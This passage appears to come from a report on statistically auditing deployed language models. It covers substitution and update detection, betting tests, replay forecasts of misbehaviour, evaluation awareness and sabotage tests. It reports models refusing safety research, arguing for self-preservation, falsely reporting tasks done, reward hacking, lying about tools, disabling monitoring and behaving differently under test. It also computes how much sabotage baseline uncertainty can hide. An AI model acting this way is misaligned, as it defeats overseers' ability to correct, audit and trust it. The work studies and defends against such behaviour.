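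Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that use a substitute model for anywhere from none to all of their answers, and averaged each test's power over that range. When the substitute was quantized to 4 bits, their test had an average power of 39% for Gemma 2 9B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 64% for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 21%, 50% and 63% for the MMD test. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

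The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. Hugging Face's API left out the space at the start of Mistral's answers, which shifted every later character by one place. The MMD test rejected equality every time when the space was missing, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored it. The rank test rejected equality 19% of the time with the space still missing.

Both tests check only whether the answers are typical of the reference model. An investigator who also knows the random numbers that the provider used can check almost every token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a formula generates the random draws from a number called the seed, so anyone with the weights and the seed can repeat them.

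Most serving software uses a seed to generate random noise, adds the noise to each token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the model scores "cat" at 2.0 and "dog" at 1.5, and the seed produces noise of 0.3 for "cat" and 1.1 for "dog". The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the provider should return "dog". If it returns "cat", the test records the gap between the totals, 0.3. Rounding differences between chips cause a few gaps even when the provider is honest, but over 98% of tokens match exactly. The investigator averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

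This was enough to identify 4-bit models almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's cache of earlier parts of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The provider normally has to share the seed, but for open-weight models an investigator can avoid this by asking for answers at temperature 0, which involves no random draw. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal activity. It needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but the provider has to collect and send the records. It also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could produce the text another way and then run it through the genuine model.

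### Cheap alarms for silent updates

An investigator must test an API repeatedly to catch an unannounced update. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the MMD test every hour would cost $146 a year per endpoint, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers' own test would cost $0.14. It sends the letter "x", requests a single token, and records the log probabilities the API reports for the most likely tokens. These vary between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages and reshuffle the data to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. In experiments, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

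They followed 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method works only where the API reports log probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints reachable through the gateway OpenRouter did so.

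*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) removes that requirement. At temperature 0, most prompts always produce the same first token, and a small change to the weights does not change it. But on some prompts two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decide between them, and the output varies between runs. Even a very small update to the weights can break the tie. The researchers look for such prompts by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping any that produce more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

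To check for an update, they sample five such prompts three times each. A model that splits evenly between two tokens will give the same token three times in a row on 25% of checks, so using only one prompt would raise many false alarms. All five prompts would do this together only about once in 1,000 checks. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

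The table compares what each test requires.

| Test | Access needed | Outputs in a typical check |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, MMD | Answers from both models | 10 answers to each of 25 prompts |
| Zhu and colleagues, ranks | API answers and the reference weights | 1 API answer to each of 100 prompts |
| Karvonen and colleagues, seeds | API answers, the reference weights, and the seed or temperature 0 | 300 tokens for 4-bit quantization |
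| Chauvin and colleagues (2025), log probabilities | Log probabilities from the API | 10 one-token answers |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026), near-ties | API answers at temperature 0 | 3 one-token answers to each of 5 prompts |

### Betting on one behaviour

An investigator cannot tell from any of these alarms whether an update made the model more harmful. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) tests for a change in one behaviour that the investigator chooses, such as toxicity. A scoring program rates every answer from 0 to 1 for that behaviour. The test then works like a series of bets on how the scores of the old and new models will differ.

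The bettor starts with wealth of 1. In each round, both models answer the same prompt, and the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of

S = 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

where b is the old model's score and b′ is the new model's. The function φ is a small neural network that turns scores into bets. Its output always stays between −½ and ½, so S can't be negative. The network learns only from earlier rounds, which means that the bettor has to choose each bet before seeing the result.

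Suppose the scorer gives 0 to a clean answer and 1 to a toxic one, and the network has learned φ(0) = 0.2 and φ(1) = −0.2. When the old model's answer is clean and the new model's is toxic, the bettor wins the round and wealth is multiplied by 1.4. In the reverse case it is multiplied by 0.6, and when the scores are equal it stays the same. At significance level α, the investigator raises the alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Eight wins in a row raise wealth to 1.4⁸ ≈ 14.8, and a ninth raises it to 20.7, which triggers the alarm. If the bettor loses one round, it takes eleven wins.

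The size of the bet matters a great deal when the difference is small. Suppose an update raises the invented coding assistant's flaw rate from 20% to 28%. If the two versions' flaws are independent, only the new program is flawed on 22.4% of prompts, and only the old one on 14.4%. If each win multiplies wealth by 1.4 and each loss by 0.6, losses almost cancel out wins, and at the average rate of growth wealth takes about 1,650 prompts to reach 20. With more cautious factors of 1.22 and 0.78, it takes about 340. Richter and colleagues train the network to make wealth grow as fast as possible, though it needs some early rounds to learn.

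### Stopping at any time

If the old and new models behave alike, b and b′ have the same distribution and S averages 1. No betting strategy can then raise the bettor's expected wealth above its starting value of 1. Imagine that the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. If that happened in more than 5% of runs, those runs alone would push the expected wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. This argument leads to Ville's inequality:

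P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The limit covers the whole run, however long it lasts, so an investigator can check the result after every answer, stop as soon as the alarm goes off, or keep going if the evidence is unclear.

Ordinary significance tests exceed their stated false-alarm rate when they are repeated as data arrives. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a standard test at 5% significance after each new score, a common way of monitoring the models that grade AI products. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

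Richter and colleagues tested how often the betting test raises false alarms by comparing each of three models with itself, using different random seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below the test's 5% limit over as many as 4,000 prompts.

To measure how well the test detects changes, they fine-tuned the three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect versions that had changed more.

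### How much change to tolerate

Almost any update changes a model slightly, so a test that allows no change may raise alarms that aren't worth investigating. Richter and colleagues add a tolerance, ε, by dividing the factor in each round by e^ε. The null hypothesis is then that the distance between the two models' scores is at most ε, where distance means the largest average difference, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any allowed betting function could achieve. Under this hypothesis, S averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the bettor still can't expect to make money.

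With ε = 0.1, the tolerance takes about 10% of the bettor's wealth every round. A win therefore multiplies wealth by 1.4 / 1.105 ≈ 1.27, and setting off the alarm takes 13 wins in a row instead of nine. When the scores are equal, the bettor loses about 10%. Only a difference large enough to make up for these deductions can set off the alarm reliably.

No value of ε is universally correct, but investigators can base it on a change they already accept. Richter and colleagues changed only Llama 3's sampling settings and measured a shift of 0.0038 in its toxicity scores. With ε set to that value, the test still flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. One of these, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that other people had trained to refuse less.

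For translation, the tolerance was the change caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

The false alarm rate was less clear with a tolerance. For one fine-tuned model, 3 of 24 runs (12.5% instead of 5%) raised an alarm at two settings where the tolerance should have prevented it. With only 24 runs, the difference could easily be luck. The true distance was also estimated, so the tolerance may have been slightly too low.

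### Which changes count as harmless

Whole-output tests can flag harmless changes. In one of the 37 suspected updates in the log-probability study, the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because the software that converts tokens into text had changed superficially. Karvonen and colleagues found that honest runs of one Qwen model with a different software library produced gaps as large as those from compressing its cache. They left that library out of their main baseline but say that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable.

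System prompts cause even more disagreement. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. The MMD test reported a different model 67% of the time, and the rank test did so 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues count these as false accusations because the provider was still serving the right model.

Their own test uses only the model's choice of tools, not its text. Each prompt offers several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to add a calendar entry, and the test applies the MMD to the choices. With 50 answers to each of 20 prompts, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Its false alarm rate with added system prompts was only 7%.

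Ignoring the system prompt is an advantage only if the prompt doesn't matter. Zhu and colleagues treated a hidden system prompt as something to detect, because a provider could use one to disable a model's safety training. In those experiments, the rank test's average power was 86% to 90%. In three incidents in 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok on X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. A test designed to ignore system prompts could easily miss cases like these.

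Even a test on whole outputs can miss a rare harmful change. If an update makes a model sabotage 1% of its answers and leaves the rest unchanged, the MMD is only one ten-thousandth of what it would be if every answer were sabotaged. A score for sabotage would pick out the relevant answers much better, but only if someone had thought of sabotage and could score it reliably. Richter and colleagues say designing such measures is still an open problem for behaviours like deception and deliberate underperformance. They also warn that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

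When a test relies on scores, a change in the grader can also look like a change in the model. Many monitoring systems compare today's scores with old ones, and the grader is often a model behind an API. Li has the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. The model under test can't affect those answers, so if their scores shift, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini grader with another, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

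This kind of comparison cannot show that the reference model was safe. If the effect CrowdStrike reported for customers in Tibet is real, it is in DeepSeek-R1's published weights. A provider that serves those weights faithfully would then pass every test of equality, and those customers would still get the same insecure code.

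## Replaying real conversations to estimate rates before release

Before a model's release, there is no real traffic from which to measure how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Standard safety tests don't measure this rate, because testers deliberately choose difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate it, called Deployment Simulation, in which the new model is given conversations that users had with the previous one.

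### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Discard the old model's answer and have the candidate model write a new one, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
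3. Run an automated audit of the new answers, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of new answers that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The new model writes only one answer in each replayed conversation. The earlier answers are still the old model's, and no user reacts to the new answer, so replaying could miss a habit that builds up over many turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

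The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API and the coding agent Codex, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

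The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded every answer, both for the forecast and for the later measurement, so an accurate forecast predicts how often GPT-5 will flag a behaviour, which may differ from how often it occurs. Fifteen of the 20 behaviours appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of GPT-5.4's answers, and at such low rates false alarms can outnumber real cases.

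### Forecasts against real traffic

The simplest check is whether a forecast gets the direction of a change right. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the usual test did so 7 times (54%).

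The sample is small, with only 13 cases. Four come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective. The difficult prompts were wrong in six cases. Three of those concerned extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not predict any change. In five cases the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.06, exact McNemar test). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

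Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which means forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when the real number is 10. Much of the correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the figures for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

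The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

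The researchers had committed in advance to testing the simulation against the assumption that nothing changes, which uses GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts for GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast p against the realised rate q:

loss = −[ q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) ]

For 11 of the 20 behaviours, the simulation had a lower (better) loss than assuming the old rates will continue, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The test therefore gives no evidence that the simulation is better overall.

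A few behaviours largely determine that average. The simulation's largest shortfall, on fabricated facts, almost cancelled its largest advantage, on lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the net difference.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because assuming no change is bound to be more accurate where less changed, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change a lot. Still, a developer can't use the old rates to predict an increase, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

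The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. A comparison with rates estimated from the difficult prompts favoured the simulation for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because the comparison also includes a correction made after the outcomes were known.

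### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the developers wanted.

It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from this period. They report that running their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 answers would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but the result covers one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch something subtler.

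For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which published the first forecasts at release, had concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely.

To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

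real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / replay on GPT-5.2's conversations)

If the replay reproduced the real product perfectly, the first ratio would differ from 1 only by chance. The second ratio measures how much of the forecast error arose because users had different conversations with the new model. It was never worse than about 2.5 for any behaviour, so imperfect replay must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error.

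The researchers suspect the main cause was replay software that generated answers differently from the real product. They have since fixed it. Tool calls are harder to replay, because a web search today may not return what it returned last month. Removing personal details can also cause errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says this step may cause the grader to flag fabricated facts where there are none.

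OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that replay has since become more realistic, but not that its forecasts have become more accurate. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its pipeline too much.

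### Rates that change from week to week

Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates of the behaviours week by week. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. The change between models exceeded the variation within a deployment only for the behaviours with the largest changes, about a quarter of the total.

Some of the weekly variation comes from OpenAI rather than users, because the company updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in service. Chance probably contributes too. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations spread over nearly 14 weeks, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, and its weekly rate could easily double by chance.

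GPT-5.2's rate is an average over weeks that may differ a lot. An investigator who compares the old model's last week with the new model's first week could therefore find a large change that the new weights did not cause. Checking several weeks of the old model's traffic first shows how much the rate varies when the model stays the same. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think that using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

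A better way to compare two models is to replay both on the same conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Differences between weeks then don't affect the comparison, nor do flaws in the replay that affect both models equally. The simulated rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and that of harmful mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each change at 10% significance without correcting for multiple comparisons, so either change could be due to chance.

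### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which change files or contact other systems. If the task is replayed on live systems, the untested model could delete real data or leak secrets. Rebuilding every system as it was during the original task is often impossible.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model write the responses that the tools would have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. They gave the simulating model four aids:

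- the original transcript, so that a repeated command can get the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of real tool calls and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

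A different judge might notice more. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged later simulations, it picked the simulated ending as the real one 42% to 43% of the time, so it could tell simulated from real slightly better than chance. Simulations that fool a judge may still not reproduce the real rate of misbehaviour, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates roughly agreed within their margins of error.

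The simulations also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI counts an action as severely misaligned if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as disabling a monitoring system. When OpenAI's staff used the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decrease. Over 54,218 replayed tasks, the grader flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks led to flags for both models, but McNemar's test still gives a useful limit. The difference between the two discordant counts is 39 however much the flags overlap, and the counts can't add up to more than 107, so

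χ² ≥ 39² / 107 ≈ 14.2

Luck would produce a value this high less than once in 5,000 tests.

The drop in flags is real, but it may overstate the improvement in behaviour. The grader relies on the model's visible reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's. Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

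### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors can't get OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

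Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though the conversations long predate the model. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if the new model's own tendencies cause it. But individual forecasts can be far off, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

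Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because the grader has to know how sure the model was to detect it.

WildChat conversations are a poor guide to how models behave as agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours related to agentic work as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times across all eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six, so the two figures were presumably calculated differently. In a separate likelihood test, forecasts for the six were also significantly worse.

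The researchers then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, asking GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri tests for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, while most WildChat conversations are ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that carries over to high-stakes situations, or that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as false statements and excessive compliance. They also warn that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, could favour OpenAI's models.

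Nobody has compared WildChat forecasts with real traffic for models from any company other than OpenAI. In the OpenAI comparison, the researchers generated answers with ChatGPT's full safety software, so an auditor who uses the API might be testing a different system.

### Failures too rare to replay

The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's real ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most 10 new behaviours to miss. To keep the total chance of a miss at 5%, each behaviour could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. A behaviour meets that condition if its expected number of appearances is 20, which gives

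20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

The audit found nothing new. This limit is nearly seven times as high as the one from the rule of three, because it requires a behaviour to appear ten times instead of once. It still assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times, and the only evidence for that comes from calculator hacking. If the audit misses subtle deception however often it occurs, the limit doesn't apply to it.

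In practice, the method cannot measure much rarer failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million would probably contain no case of it, and meeting the researchers' standard of 10 appearances would take about 200 million.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the imbalance. If risky conversations make up 1% of traffic and half of the sample, each failure found among them counts as one-fiftieth of a failure in the estimate. This requires knowing which conversations are risky. A new model may also have abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked, and the old conversations won't contain the requests that people make once those abilities or tools are available.

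## What fails when the model adapts

Counting misbehaviour across outputs assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, that the investigator knows how often an innocent model would show the same behaviour, and that the grader can see what matters. An adaptive model, whose behaviour depends on whether or how it expects someone to check it, can undermine all three assumptions. The second is doubtful even for a model that doesn't adapt.

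### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that its alignment was being tested, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight process.

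| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

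Two private sets of tests, not shown in the table, gave similar results, so the copies recognised 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

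A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, and thinking about it may not change how the model behaves. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME problem as a test, but it metagamed on only 1.5% of them. It was much more suspicious in tests for scheming, which give a model a chance to pursue a goal against its developers' wishes. Williams and colleagues also report that such thoughts seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

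A short calculation shows how much depends on the step from recognition to action. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate p when it suspects nothing. It recognises a share r of test prompts, and in a share a of those it behaves perfectly because of what it has recognised. The test then measures

p_test = p × (1 − r × a)

If p is 1%, r is 99% and the model always acts on its recognition, the test measures 0.01%, a hundred times too low. If it does so only a tenth of the time, the test measures 0.90%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The figures in the first column of the table are consistent with both cases.

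Replaying real traffic avoids most of this problem. The same formula applies to real use, since a model sometimes mistakes a real user for a tester. With r at 5.12% in replays and 5.38% in real use, the misbehaviour rates would differ by at most 0.3% in relative terms, even if the model acted on every suspicion.

That calculation assumes that the model recognises replays no better than its copies did. The copies judged one transcript at a time, without a real conversation for comparison, and a later model may be better at spotting small flaws in the simulation. In simulated coding tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra mentioned more often than its predecessor that it was being evaluated. Replays also contain mostly ordinary requests, so they can show how often a model invents facts but give it few chances to commit serious sabotage, which it might have a reason to hide.

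### No confirmed sabotage in four models

Researchers usually have to invent the opportunity when they test whether models would sabotage important work without being told to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

Each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its task might be to write training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or to choose a monitor to flag suspicious traffic. The researchers varied the goal of the research, the type of work, whether a user was present, and whether the assistant was working on itself or another model. Another model played the user and wrote the tools' responses. Nobody asked the assistant to sabotage anything, but in most scenarios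 the model playing the user had instructions to convince the assistant that the task was against its interests.

A grader flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the assistant had given reasonable grounds for a less than ideal choice. Souly and colleagues can't fully rule out sabotage in these cases, but they think it more likely that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

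Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation was worth keeping, or that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training. In runs without a user, they often reported a task as finished without having attempted it, which the researchers treat as another form of refusal. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but each refusal removes an opportunity for sabotage, so the tests contain fewer real trials than transcripts.

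The value of finding no cases depends on what kind of saboteur the investigator has in mind. Suppose that a model sabotages 10% of such tasks and the grader and reviewers together catch half of the cases. The chance of finding nothing in 100 independent tasks is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

so a clean result would be strong evidence against a model like this. Now suppose that the model sabotages its work only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and is never that confident in these scenarios. It would produce no cases, exactly like an honest model. The likelihood ratio is 1, and running more of the same scenarios would not change it.

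Even for the less cautious saboteur, the 3/n rule gives a useful limit only if the investigator knows what share of sabotage cases the grader would catch. Souly and colleagues found the grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed examples of sabotage, so they relied on human review instead. That review filtered out the grader's false alarms but gave little information about any sabotage the grader missed.

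### Realistic surroundings and suspicious tasks

To make the tests realistic, Souly and colleagues started from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and added a close copy of the tools and instructions in Claude Code. They ran ordinary tasks in this setting and paired the transcripts with real ones from the institute's staff. When three Claude models were asked which transcript in each pair was the test, the best of them was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

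The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. The models often explained that the work was unusually sensitive, so the problem was the task rather than its surroundings. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 17.1% when it reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute couldn't see its full reasoning. After mentioning a test, the models often still did the task and later wrote as if the situation were real.

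The researchers argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable but needn't invalidate the results. If a model would be equally suspicious of the same sensitive work in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour there. This defence is reasonable for a model that sees only the task, but weaker for one that in real use also sees evidence that the work is real, such as months of consistent records or a web page that no tester could have written.

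Some anecdotal evidence supports the tests. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help the institute's staff with their actual research, once when someone only wanted the scenario descriptions reformatted. The refusals in the tests were therefore not purely a reaction to being tested.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all by the same outside partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. In a hacking exercise, a model that believes such instructions has good reason to attack. Test results can therefore overstate as well as understate how often a model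 would do harm.

### How much sabotage a baseline can hide

Suppose that a model behaves the same in tests and in use, and that an honest coding assistant leaves an accidental flaw in 1% of its programs. Over n programs with an innocent flaw rate p, luck makes the number of innocent flaws vary with a standard deviation of

√( n × p × (1 − p) )

For a million programs, the standard deviation of the flaw count is √9,900, or about 100. The investigator expects 10,000 innocent flaws and sets an alarm three standard deviations higher, at 10,300. A saboteur that adds fewer than 300 flaws will go undetected more often than not.

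The number of flaws that random variation can mask grows with the square root of the number of programs. With 100 times as many programs, it can mask ten times as many flaws, but their share of the output is only a tenth as large. If random variation were the only obstacle, an investigator with enough programs could detect any constant rate of sabotage, however low.

Uncertainty about the baseline is a harder limit. If the investigator estimates that honest models produce flaws in 1% of programs, but that estimate could be off by a tenth of its value, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%. An honest model might produce 11,000 flaws in a million programs, so 1,000 deliberate flaws on top of 10,000 accidental ones would not stand out. A larger sample or a more refined test of the suspect model's programs wouldn't solve this, because the investigator lacks information about honest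 models.

| Programs | Expected innocent flaws | Flaws that luck can hide | Flaws that a baseline uncertain by a tenth can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 90,000 | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |

In this example, the two limits are equal at about 90,000 programs. Beyond that, the investigator gains more by studying honest flaw rates than by collecting more of the suspect's programs.

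A saboteur can also hide flaws within the investigator's uncertainty about the honest flaw rate. To avoid accusing an honest model with a flaw rate of 1.1%, the investigator would have to set the alarm threshold at about 11,300 flaws in a million programs. If the honest rate were really 0.9%, a saboteur could add about 2,300 flaws without triggering the alarm.

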